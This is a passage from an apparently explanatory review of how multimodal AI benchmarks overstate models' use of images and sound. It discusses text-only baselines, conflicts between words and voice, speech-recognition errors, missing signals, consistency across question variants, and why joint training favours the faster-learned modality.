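If a text-only model has an expected score of seven on ten four-option questions, it can answer six from the text and, on average, gets one of the other four right by chance. With two options per question, the same score would mean it can answer only four from the text. A stronger language model might get nine right from the same words, so a text-only score is a minimum for what text can earn. Test-set stress-testing, in which researchers train a text-only model on the test questions, can find cues that an ordinary baseline misses.

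### Sentiment in video reviews

The evidence that scores depend heavily on text is strongest for CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, two sets of YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. *Knowledge-Guided Dynamic Modality Attention Fusion Framework for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which models classified clips into two sentiment classes. Accuracy was above 80% with text and little over 50% without it.

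Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer system in *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction*. They randomly dropped inputs during training, so the model had already processed clips with missing signals. The table shows how often the model correctly labelled a clip negative or positive, averaged over three runs.

| Input | CMU-MOSI | CMU-MOSEI |
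|---|---|---|
| Text | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Sound | 58.5% | 63.8% |
| Video | 58.6% | 65.3% |
| Sound and video | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| Text and sound | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| Text and video | 84.9% | 86.1% |

Adding sound or video to the text changed accuracy by at most a third of a point. On CMU-MOSI, the largest gain is fewer than two test clips. The comparison has no version with text, sound and video all complete, so we can't tell from it whether sound and video help more together.

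The 65% on CMU-MOSEI may also make the video look more informative than it is. When Geng and colleagues grouped neutral clips with positive ones, the video-only model had an accuracy of 71.0% and an F1 of 59.0%. If 71% of the clips were non-negative, a program that always answered "non-negative" would get almost exactly these scores, assuming F1 was weighted by class size, as is usual for these datasets. The model may have learned little from the video beyond which answer was more common.

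The speakers' voices and faces may carry more information than these results suggest. Feng and colleagues' experiments processed the text with BERT, a pretrained language model, but used numerical features supplied with the datasets for sound and video. Better descriptions of the sound might raise the sound-only score. In the Apple study of podcasts, a classifier that used Whisper's description of the sound agreed far more closely with human ratings of valence than one that used conventional measurements. But Whisper is a speech recogniser, so its description probably includes information about the words, which a classifier could use even without a transcript.

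Text may dominate these datasets because people reviewing a film usually say whether it was good. A company that sorts video reviews could reasonably rely on a system that mostly uses the transcript, provided the company's own transcripts are as accurate as those in the datasets. But a company looking for angry customers who use polite words could not rely on such a system, because a system can score 85% on CMU-MOSI without detecting anger in a speaker's voice.

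### A more even spread in CH-SIMS

CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset of 2,281 film and television clips, has separate sentiment labels for the words, the voice and the picture, as well as one for the whole clip. Feng and colleagues used these labels to count how often each signal was dominant, meaning that its label was close to the overall one. In CH-SIMS and its larger successor, CH-SIMS v2, each signal was dominant in 45% to 60% of clips, and a clip could have more than one dominant signal. In about half the clips, at least one signal had a different polarity from the whole, such as cheerful words in a clip that people rated negative overall.

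These counts describe the clips, not how any model uses them. Feng and colleagues also removed each signal from their own system and measured how well its predictions correlated with the human ratings.

| Input | CMU-MOSI | CH-SIMS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.795 | 0.759 |
| Without text | 0.235 | 0.562 |
| Without video | 0.795 | 0.645 |
| Without sound | 0.770 | 0.721 |

Removing the text reduced the system's correlation by 70% on CMU-MOSI but only 26% on CH-SIMS v2. Video made a clear difference to the correlation on CH-SIMS v2 but none on CMU-MOSI. Feng and colleagues conclude that the three signals are evenly important in the Chinese dataset. This goes too far, because removing text still hurt performance the most, both for this system and for the two older ones they tested.

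The dataset with actors has the more even spread. Scriptwriters and actors can have a facial expression contradict a line of dialogue, and people reviewing a film alone have less reason to do this. Staged material can therefore be a better test of whether a system uses several signals, even if it is less useful for estimating accuracy on home video.

### Image questions that need no image

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 18 benchmarks that test general-purpose models on questions paired with pictures, 23,250 questions in all. They gave the text of each question, without its image, to five models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every question eight times, for a total of 40 answers per question.

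The average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers college-level subjects. If every question had four options, correcting for random guessing would lower these scores to about 56% and 35%. The models tested were mostly small and cheap, so the strongest models might score higher from text alone.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model may answer correctly from the text alone because the wording or answer options leave only one plausible answer, or because it already knows the fact the question asks for. They did not measure these two causes separately, and the causes can overlap. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a question about the colour of a sidewalk whose wording and options strongly favour "gray". Recognising "gray" as the likely answer still requires knowing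 what colour sidewalks usually are.

Researchers could separate the causes by changing the text further. A model that receives only the answer options can succeed only through patterns in them. If it receives the question without the options, it can't eliminate implausible answers. Background knowledge is harder to remove, but it wouldn't help with a question about an invented country on an invented map.

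A model may also answer from memory if it saw a published question and its answer during training. A text-only test cannot distinguish memorization from background knowledge, but memorization would not help the model with a new question on the same subject.

Yuan and colleagues removed every question on which text-only accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes-or-no questions, which took out 9,465 questions (40.7% of the total). This rule is fairly lenient, since a four-option question could stay even if text-only accuracy was twice the chance rate. They then removed questions that nearly all models answered correctly with the image, and questions with faulty answers or scoring. The remaining 7,262 questions make up MMGist.

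Across 27 models, average scores were 20 points lower on MMGist than on the full collection. Removing questions that models find easy lowers any average, so this drop does not measure how much text had inflated the scores. The ranking hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and the same top three, though a few models moved, including GPT-5 (fifth to eighth) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (18th to 22nd).

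So a benchmark can contain many questions that need no image and still rank models much as a filtered one does. But the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because every MMGist question was also in the full collection and, as in the Chatbot Arena comparison, the models differed widely in ability. General ability may raise a model's score both on questions that need the image and on those that don't, which would preserve the ranking even if the unfiltered score was a poor measure of visual ability.

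### An exam on which removing images halves the score

Removing images lowers scores much more on KMMMU, a set of Korean exam questions in subjects from engineering to law. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) found in *KMMMU* that Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without images, and GPT-5-Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%. They apparently ran this test on KMMMU-Adv, a subset of 627 especially hard questions, since the scores with images match those reported for that subset.

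Part of this dependence on images comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They started with about 68,000 and removed every question that any of four multimodal models answered correctly, which left 3,466. For KMMMU-Adv, they kept only questions that three more models also got wrong. The filtering models received the text as well as the image, so this also removed many questions they could have answered from the text alone.

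In the full dataset, 69% of questions have text inside the image. One image shows a passage from a quarrying regulation with two numbers left blank, and the question asks for those numbers. Without the image, a model doesn't have the sentence it is supposed to complete. A large drop in score on such questions when the image is removed shows that the model needed the image, but it may have needed it only for the text.

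Each model also kept about 45% of its score without images. GPT-5-Mini still answered 60 questions correctly, and Lee and colleagues inspected all of them. In some, the text gave most of the conditions that determined the answer. In others, the model could use general knowledge of the subject, eliminate options, or infer the answer from the form of the numbers. The same factors raise text-only scores on MMMU. GPT-5-Mini will also have guessed some answers correctly.

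### Why it helps to test people without the images

If a model's score barely changes without images, either the model failed to use them or they contained little that would help. People's scores can help distinguish these explanations. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GroupToM-Bench*, ran this comparison on 240 invented scenes, each with a dialogue and one AI-generated picture of a group whose members hide some of what they think. The questions are about what individuals believe or want and what the group will end up doing.

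| | With image | Text only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.6% | 85.6% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.1% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0% | 54.5% | 0.5 points |

The figures are averages over the seven types of question. People lost 4.0 points without the pictures, so the pictures must contain some useful information. GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points, so it apparently got less from them than people did. GPT-4o's result alone could have meant that the pictures contained little useful information.

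Tang and colleagues describe the models' small losses as severe visual blindness, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. People kept about 95% of their score without the pictures, so even perfect use of the pictures may add only a few points on this test. Weaker models also have less to lose, because removing the pictures can't lower their score on questions they already get wrong. As a share of the original score, people lost 4.5% and GPT-4o lost 3.2%, a smaller gap than in points. Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.9%, so the claim of visual blindness is better supported for that model.

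Poor use of the pictures cannot explain why the models did so much worse than people overall, because with text alone, people still scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions can be answered from the dialogue, and they plan to filter these out. A better test of vision would use only the questions that people get right with the picture and wrong without it.

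### Misinformation tests that one signal can pass

Papadopoulos and colleagues found in 2023 that models given only the text or only the image could outperform models given both on two widely used datasets, VMU-Twitter and COSMOS, even though detecting misleading posts seems to require both. A true caption and a genuine photograph can mislead when paired. The team then built a benchmark called VERITE to avoid the problem they had found in the two datasets.

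They blame this partly on what they call asymmetric misinformation, where either the image or the text contains the falsehood and the other adds little. For example, a made-up claim about a politician may come with an ordinary portrait. A text-only model can learn how such claims tend to be worded, while the portrait would only distract a multimodal model. VERITE excludes these cases and uses each image and each caption in both truthful and misleading pairs, so neither alone indicates whether a pair is truthful.

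Platforms receive made-up claims paired with ordinary portraits, so a text-only model that detects them is useful. But its score on such posts is not evidence that it would detect when a real photograph of one flood has a caption about another.

### Measuring what a model uses when it has everything

Comparing scores with and without an input can be a poor way to tell which inputs a question requires. Zhang and colleagues had people label 3,000 questions from three benchmarks, including MMMU, by whether the text alone, the image alone, either one, or only the two together was enough to answer. They tried to predict these labels from models' accuracy with different inputs removed. A simple rule based on the differences in accuracy was right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

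Zhang and colleagues' own method, SRCoD, was right 61.3% of the time when judged against human labels. It combines the models' answers with a separate estimate of how much information the text and image share about the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that the human labels are imperfect because they depend on what the annotators knew. SRCoD also classifies questions, so it does not show how a particular model reached its answer.

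One of their examples shows why removing an input can mislead. A question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights Wyoming. Either the name or the map is enough to identify the state, so removing one may not change the model's answer, even if the model used both.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, deal with this by averaging over the order in which the inputs arrive. Let $p_0$ be the probability a model gives the correct answer with neither input, $p_t$ with text, $p_v$ with the image and $p_{tv}$ with both. The contribution of the text is

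$$\phi_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_t - p_0) + (p_{tv} - p_v)\right]$$

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.25 with neither input, 0.70 with text alone, 0.50 with the image alone and 0.80 with both. Removing the image lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.70, which suggests that the image contributes 0.10. Its Shapley value is 0.175, because that averages the 0.10 with the 0.25 the image adds when there is no text. The text's Shapley value is 0.375, and the two values add up to the full gain of 0.55. By this measure, the text accounts for 68% of the gain and the image for 32%.

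MM-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to individual words and image patches, then adds up the size of their effects for each signal. It measures influence on the model's output whether or not the answer is right. A model that relies heavily on pictures but misinterprets them would therefore get a high image share, even though removing the pictures might not lower its accuracy.

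Another measure, the empirical multimodally additive projection (EMAP), tests whether a model combines its inputs or uses them separately. Hessel and Lee, who proposed it in 2020, pair every text in a test set with every image and record the model's score $f$ for each pair. They then replace the score for text $t_i$ and image $v_j$ with

$$\hat f(t_i, v_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} f(t_i, v_k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} f(t_k, v_j) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} f(t_k, v_l)$$

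where $n$ is the number of examples. The first term is the average score for that text across all images, the second is the average for that image across all texts, and the third is the overall average. The new score can depend on both signals, but not on how they interact. If accuracy stays the same after the replacement, the model did not need interactions between text and image to earn its score, although it may have used both.

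A model can do well on some tasks that seem to require combining text and image without modeling interactions between the two. In the three skunk memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, for example, the compliment about someone's smell and the picture of the skunk could each add half a point to a "mean" score. If a meme needed one point to be flagged, only the meme with both would be flagged.

Both measures still depend on inputs that the model would not normally receive. Shapley values require inputs with words or image patches removed, and EMAP requires mismatched pairs, such as a question about Wyoming with a photograph of a banana. Neither measure shows whether a model uses a signal that is relevant to the task. A model that relies on a website's logo in the corner of a meme would still get credit for using the image.

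## What happens when signals conflict, degrade or go missing

Researchers can test which inputs a model uses by withholding one, such as a picture or a recording, or by supplying them all and altering one. For example, they can pair cheerful words with an angry voice, put a wrong word in a transcript or add street noise. Noise and wrong words leave the correct answer unchanged, so any drop in accuracy means more wrong answers for the user. Tests with conflicting signals are harder to interpret because the researchers have to decide which signal should determine the correct answer.

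### Neutral words in an emotional voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced LISTEN, which tests whether language models that accept sound judge emotion by the voice or by the words. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions. In one, the words are neutral ("It's eleven o'clock") while the voice expresses various emotions. In another, the words and the voice express the same emotion. A third uses sarcastic lines from television shows, in which the words and the voice conflict, and a fourth uses sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. Where there were words, the models received the transcript, the recording or both. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the six models tested. The sixth accepts only text.

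| | Neutral words, recording | Neutral words, recording and transcript | Sarcasm, recording and transcript | No words, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 16.9 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 19.8 | 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 25.3 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
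| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 22.7 |

The recording already contains the words, so a transcript adds almost no information. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni scored 14 points lower when it also received one, which suggests that the neutral text made the model rely less on the voice. The wording of the question also changed, which may have contributed to the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 points from the same change, so adding a transcript does not always lower the score.

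Chen and colleagues compare the scores with three chance levels. One is random guessing, which gives 12.5% in the neutral-words condition, and another is always giving the most common answer. The third allows for a model's own habits. If $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$ and $q_i$ is how often $i$ is correct, a program that gave answers at the same rates without using the input would score

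$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

When the models received only the neutral transcripts, "neutral" was always the correct answer, so a program could match Gemini 2.5 Pro's 96.6% by giving that answer equally often without reading anything. Gemini's 41.7% with both the recording and the transcript is more informative. Chance on this measure was 12.9%, so the model clearly used the voice to some extent.

The sarcasm results are much weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.6 points higher than always giving the most common answer would, but with at most 381 questions, the margin of error is about five points. Without words, every model scored below that baseline. The models could not know which answer was most common, so the third chance level is the fairer comparison, and they beat it by 6 to 11 points.

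All the recordings with neutral words come from acted datasets, including CREMA-D and RAVDESS, so LISTEN, like those datasets, is more useful for testing ability than for estimating error rates on calls. A score of 35% is also better than it may look, since human listeners scored only 40.9% on the voices in CREMA-D.

### Text that contradicts the voice

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues built a similar test with 3,594 items. In some items, the text contradicts the voice, for instance by describing a female speaker as male. They tested six openly available models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. On average, the models followed the text on 78% of the mismatched items.

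A model may follow the text because it ignores the voice or because it cannot interpret the voice. For the emotion items, Banerjee and colleagues also measured accuracy without any text, which helps distinguish these two explanations. Random guessing on these items would give 12.5% accuracy.

| Model | Correct from the voice alone | Followed the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Audex | 60.9% | 98.7% |
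| Qwen2-Audio | 54.1% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| SALMONN | 15.0% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 13.5% | 93.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.9% | 78.3% |

The last three models identified emotions from the voice alone at or near chance, so they had little besides the text to use. Audex and Qwen2-Audio identified more than half of the emotions by voice but still followed the text almost every time. Their results are the study's best evidence that models disregard information they could have used.

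Banerjee and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal representation of the sound. The classifier was 100% accurate, so this information had reached the language model. They then blocked the model's middle layers from using the false statement while it wrote a free-form answer. The share of answers that repeated the false statement fell from 100% to 43% for gender and from 100% to 38% for emotion. Accuracy did not fall on items where text and voice agreed, so the block had not simply damaged the model. These experiments used only about 30 items of each kind.

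The recordings again come from actors, and Banerjee and colleagues note that conflicts in natural conversation may be less clear-cut. The written claims are also unusually direct. A call centre's transcript records what the caller said and seldom misdescribes how the caller sounded.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) tests models with a true description instead. The model receives a plain transcript, the recording, or a transcript with the emotion named in brackets, such as "(with anger)". On acted datasets including CREMA-D, models did better with the recording than with the plain transcript, so they got some information from the voice. They did better still when the text named the emotion, but this further improvement is a weak measure of what they missed in the recording, because the bracketed words state the answer and a voice may be ambiguous even to people.

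### Mismatches already present in recordings

Researchers can also look for mismatches in existing recordings. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) scored each clip by how far apart its words and voice were in valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the speaker seems), then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-audio made more errors on clips with a larger mismatch. The table gives the odds ratio for error with each one standard deviation increase in mismatch, after adjusting for the emotion, the clip's length and other factors. At an odds ratio of 1.2, a 40% chance of error becomes about 44%.

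| Dataset | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05 (acted, scripted sentences) | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD (sitcom dialogue) | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| CMU-MOSEI (YouTube monologues) | 1.22 | 1.20 |

Jing and Laban interpret the right-hand column as the harm done by combining two signals that disagree. This interpretation is doubtful for CMU-MOSEI, because mismatch predicted errors just as well when the model never received the sound. Mismatch may simply mark clips whose words are hard to interpret. The MELD figures are too close together to show any additional harm from the sound. Only the most artificial of the three datasets supports their interpretation, and that result depends partly on the software that rated the voices.

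Simple classifiers trained on the same ratings of words and voice did better on mismatched clips from eNTERFACE'05 than on matched ones, so a mismatch can be a useful clue. But the classifiers had learned from that dataset, whereas GPT-audio had only a written instruction.

Adding the recording lowered GPT-audio's accuracy on MELD from 59.7% to 58.0% with a short instruction and from 60.6% to 54.0% with a longer one. It raised accuracy on eNTERFACE'05 by 3 and 9 points, though that test set has only about 120 clips. The MELD test left out 536 of 2,610 lines because none of their words had an emotion rating. These include lines such as "Okay." and "What?", where the voice may matter most.

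### How one misheard word changes a prediction

A sentiment model takes the speech recogniser's transcript and converts each word into numbers that reflect how people use it. In the CMU-MOSI clip where "upset" was transcribed as "set", the text became "And I was really set about it". Only one word in seven is wrong, a word error rate of 14%. But the model can now detect the negative feeling only from the voice or face, which barely affect its predictions on this dataset. An error in "about" instead would have given the same error rate and probably left the prediction unchanged.

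In 2022, Wu and colleagues measured how much speech recognition errors hurt performance by replacing the manual transcripts of CMU-MOSI with the output of three speech recognisers. They then tested Self-MM, one of the best sentiment models of the time, on each version.

| Transcripts | Word error rate | Clips with a misheard sentiment word | Accuracy, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | | | 82.5% |
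| iFlytek | 23.9% | 10.6% | 80.3% |
| IBM | 29.7% | 17.6% | 77.3% |
| SpeechBrain | 37.5% | 26.5% | 73.7% |

They apparently used the machine transcripts in training too, so the model could adapt to the errors. A model trained on clean text might lose more.

With IBM's transcripts, Self-MM misclassified 29.9% of the clips that had a misheard sentiment word and 15.8% of the others. If the misheard words caused that whole difference, they would explain about 2.5 points of the 5.2-point loss. The estimate is rough, partly because the two rates imply an overall error rate of about 18%, while the table implies 23%. Clips with a misheard sentiment word may also be harder for other reasons, such as mumbled speech.

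Later speech recognisers did much less harm. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (Li, Bell and Lai, 2024) compared eleven of them on three datasets. On the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, a text-only classifier scored 63.2% with manual transcripts and 63.0% with the best machine transcripts, which had a word error rate of 12%. It scored 52.8% with the worst, which had an error rate of 40%. On CMU-MOSI, transcripts from one version of Whisper had an error rate of 19% but led to a score of 83.2%, against 82.5% with manual transcripts. That difference is about five test clips, which is too few to conclude that the errors helped, but it does suggest they did no harm.

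The two worst recognisers on CMU-MOSI had almost the same error rates (41.8% and 41.6%), but accuracy was 72.4% with one and 69.8% with the other. Accuracy can therefore depend on which words a recogniser gets wrong as well as how many. A company choosing a recogniser for sentiment analysis could count errors in sentiment words separately.

Li and colleagues had planned to include MELD, which comes from a sitcom with audience laughter, but dropped it because speech recognisers got between 30% and 64% of the words wrong, depending on the recogniser. They considered emotion recognition on such poor transcripts impractical. The finding that machine transcripts do little harm to emotion recognition therefore applies to fairly clear speech. A company whose calls are as hard to transcribe as MELD would have to test its own recordings.

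### Sound as a backup for bad text

Other signals become more valuable when the text is unreliable. On IEMOCAP, Li and colleagues' text-only classifier lost about 10 points with the worst transcripts, while versions that also used sound lost only about 4.

*Reading Between the Waves* (Freisinger, Seeberger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, detecting where a YouTube video changes topic. The study trained models to decide whether each sentence starts a new topic. Its own model, MultiSeg, uses the transcript and two seconds of sound on each side of the gap between sentences. That sound may include a pause, a change of speaker or a burst of music. The paper compares MultiSeg with MiniSeg+, a text-only model more than twice as large.

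| Transcripts | Word error rate | F1, text only | F1, text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 48.8 | 53.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.6% | 44.8 | 50.6 |
| Whisper tiny | 24.9% | 43.1 | 50.4 |
| Vosk-small | 38.1% | 36.1 | 47.2 |

With the worst transcripts, F1 fell by 12.8 points for the text-only model and 5.8 for MultiSeg, which also uses sound. MultiSeg's lead therefore grew from 4 points on the original transcripts to 11. A benchmark that supplies accurate transcripts can understate how much a system benefits from sound.

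Sound could not replace the text, though. A version of MultiSeg that used only sound scored 34.9. MultiSeg and MiniSeg+ use different text models, so some of the difference in robustness may come from their design.

In all these experiments, the transcripts got worse because researchers used a weaker recogniser on the same recordings. On a bad phone line, the noise that causes transcription errors also reaches the part of the system that analyses the voice, so sound would be a less reliable backup than these results suggest. The experiments are closer to the case of a company that saves money by running a small recogniser on clear recordings.

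### Noise and missing signals

In *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, Tiwari, Chakraborty and Kopparapu (2025) trained emotion models on clean IEMOCAP speech, then mixed recorded noise from a workplace, a cafeteria, a home, a bus and a street into the test clips at five volumes. The speech and labels stayed the same, so the noise must have caused any drop in performance.

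Their baseline classified arousal as high or low. Its F1 was 77.7 on clean speech and 50.8 to 52.8 in noise, depending on the noise type. When it classified valence as positive or negative, F1 fell from 66.7 on clean speech to between 46.0 and 47.5 in noise. With two classes, scores near 50 are close to what guessing would give. The team's own method scored only 1 to 4 points higher than the baseline in noise.

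This baseline may be unusually fragile because it used 88 conventional measurements of the sound. In the Apple study of podcasts, noise degraded the performance of conventional measurements far more than that of large pretrained speech models. Mixing in noise also leaves out some effects of a noisy place. People raise their voices on a busy street, for example, and a phone's noise suppression may remove part of the speech along with the traffic noise.

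Researchers usually simulate missing signals by deleting parts of the input at random. Geng and colleagues name sensor failures, unstable transmission, background noise and privacy limits as causes of missing data, then simulate them all by random deletion at rates from 0 to 90%. Their system was 73.3% accurate on CMU-MOSI, apparently averaged over these rates, compared with 72.6% for the best earlier system, but it had the advantage of being trained on this kind of fault. Every system got worse as more data went missing.

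Real faults cluster by device, place and user. Suppose 100 people each send ten clips to a system that is 85% accurate with a transcript and 59% accurate without one, roughly the figures that Geng and colleagues report with and without text on CMU-MOSI. If 10% of the transcripts are missing, average accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 85\% + 0.1 \times 59\% = 82.4\%$$

When transcripts are deleted at random, most people lose one or two and the system remains useful to nearly everyone. But if the recogniser cannot handle the accents or phones of ten people, the system scores 59% on everything those ten send. The average is the same in both cases, so it does not show that the product fails for one customer in ten.

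Signals also fail together. If the transcript and the sound each went missing independently in 10% of clips, both would be missing in 1%. But a broken microphone removes both at once, so the true figure could be close to 10%. A test that randomly deletes each signal independently therefore includes too many cases where one signal can stand in for the other, which makes a system look more robust than it is.

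A signal may also be missing for a reason related to what the system is trying to predict. For example, someone who is upset may switch off the camera, so the missing video is itself a clue. A more realistic test would record when and for whom signals fail in a working product, remove signals from complete recordings in the same pattern, and report accuracy for each type of device and for the worst-served users.

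### Close variants of easy questions

A model can also fail on intact inputs when only a detail of the question changes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 short questions in 136 groups of four. They describe each group as one original and three variants that test the same skill at the same difficulty but use different names, wording or layout, and may have a different correct answer. The questions in 79 groups come with an image. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

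Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues report the chance that a model would answer correctly on four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 answers in all. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six on question $j$, the score for a group is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its consistency score is 5 out of 15, or 33%. One wrong answer lowers the consistency score sharply, and it would also matter a lot to someone who needs every answer to be right.

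| Model | Accuracy on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, maths and symbols | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

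Both measures rank these six models in the same order, but the best ones are much closer in ordinary accuracy than in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16. Some of Opus's shortfall comes from refusals and cut-off answers, and counting these as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its group. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on different questions were unrelated, it would get all 16 answers right in about 77% of groups (0.938 to the fourth power). It actually did so in 80.5%. Different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three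 questions had only 11 wrong answers in total, so a test that included only one of those three would have suggested that the task was nearly solved.

An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving the image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and a second AI judge gave almost the same share. Gemini 4 Carbon apparently could not correct such mistakes by reasoning. When the researchers reduced its reasoning from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on maths and symbols but by only 3 points on vision.

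The team kept only questions that at least one model from a panel had got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting questions. Most of the questions with images use pictures that Gemini generated, so results on ordinary photographs could differ.

They also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people tried each original question, without a calculator or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. Nobody tried the variants or repeated a question. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each of four variants correctly and made mistakes independently, they would get all four right only 68% of the time, and all 16 answers right 21% of the time. People's mistakes are probably not independent, and someone who cared about the result would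 check their work, so a fair comparison would need people to take the full test.

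## Why training can favour language, and attempts to correct it

Sentiment systems usually lose far more accuracy without the text than without the sound, and some speech models follow written words even when the voice contradicts them. This may be because the words are more useful, or because training stopped improving the rest of the network once the text branch was good enough. Developers can correct the second problem by changing how they train the system, but if the words are more useful, there may be nothing to correct.

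### One error signal for two branches

Take a classifier that decides whether a video clip is positive. One branch of the network turns the words into a score $s_t$, another turns the sound into a score $s_a$, and the model adds the two to get a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_t+s_a)}}$$

Training changes the weights to reduce a penalty, which for a positive clip is $-\log p$. The change to an audio weight $w_a$ is proportional to

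$$(1-p)\,\frac{\partial s_a}{\partial w_a}$$

The first factor, the error signal, is the same for both branches, while the second depends on the audio branch. At the start, $p$ and the error signal are both 0.5. Suppose the text branch learns quickly and raises its score to 2.94 while the audio score stays at zero. Now $p$ is 0.95 and the error signal is 0.05, so this clip moves the audio weights only a tenth as far as before.

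Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, derive the same result for any number of classes. Their network concatenates the outputs of its two branches, placing them side by side, and passes them to one final layer, whose output is also a sum of two parts.

This simple case omits that the text branch's own updates shrink by the same factor, so text benefits only because it learned first. It also omits that clips the text branch gets wrong still produce large errors. If the text branch gives 90 of 100 positive clips a probability of 0.95 and the other ten a probability of 0.2, those ten supply 64% of the total error signal, so the audio branch learns mostly from the clips where it could help.

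That stops working if the text branch memorises the ten clips. Little error then remains for the audio branch to learn from, even though the text branch will fail on similar clips later. However, many developers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weaker error signal need not mean smaller steps.

Peng and colleagues tested whether undertraining happens, using VGGSound, a large video dataset built around sounds. They trained a network on sound and video together, froze each branch, and trained a new classifier on that branch's output. Each branch did clearly worse than a network trained on that signal alone, although the joint model was the most accurate. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, found the same on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotion clips. In both studies the video branch lost more accuracy than the audio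 branch, so the problem is not specific to language.

### What theory predicts about joint training

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a multimodal network comes to rely on whichever signal it learns from fastest and then neglects the others. They call this the greedy learner hypothesis. It assumes that the signals all help predict the answer, but differ in how much they help and how quickly the network learns from them.

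The researchers measured reliance on each signal in a network that recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements. Each signal has its own branch, and the branches exchange information. Replacing the depth information that reached the colour branch with its training average lowered that branch's accuracy by 63%. Doing the reverse lowered the depth branch's accuracy by 1%. This shows a strong imbalance, but depth may just be the better signal for gestures. Counteracting the imbalance during training improved accuracy on new data in three datasets, which is stronger support for the hypothesis. None of these datasets involved language.

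*Modality Competition*, by contrast, contains a proof. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) analyse a simplified network with one layer per signal, whose outputs it adds. Each class has one characteristic feature in each signal, and occasionally a signal is too weak to identify the class. Let $\Gamma$ be how strongly a branch responds to its feature. Early in training, it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{\text{new}} \approx \Gamma + \eta A\,\Gamma^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

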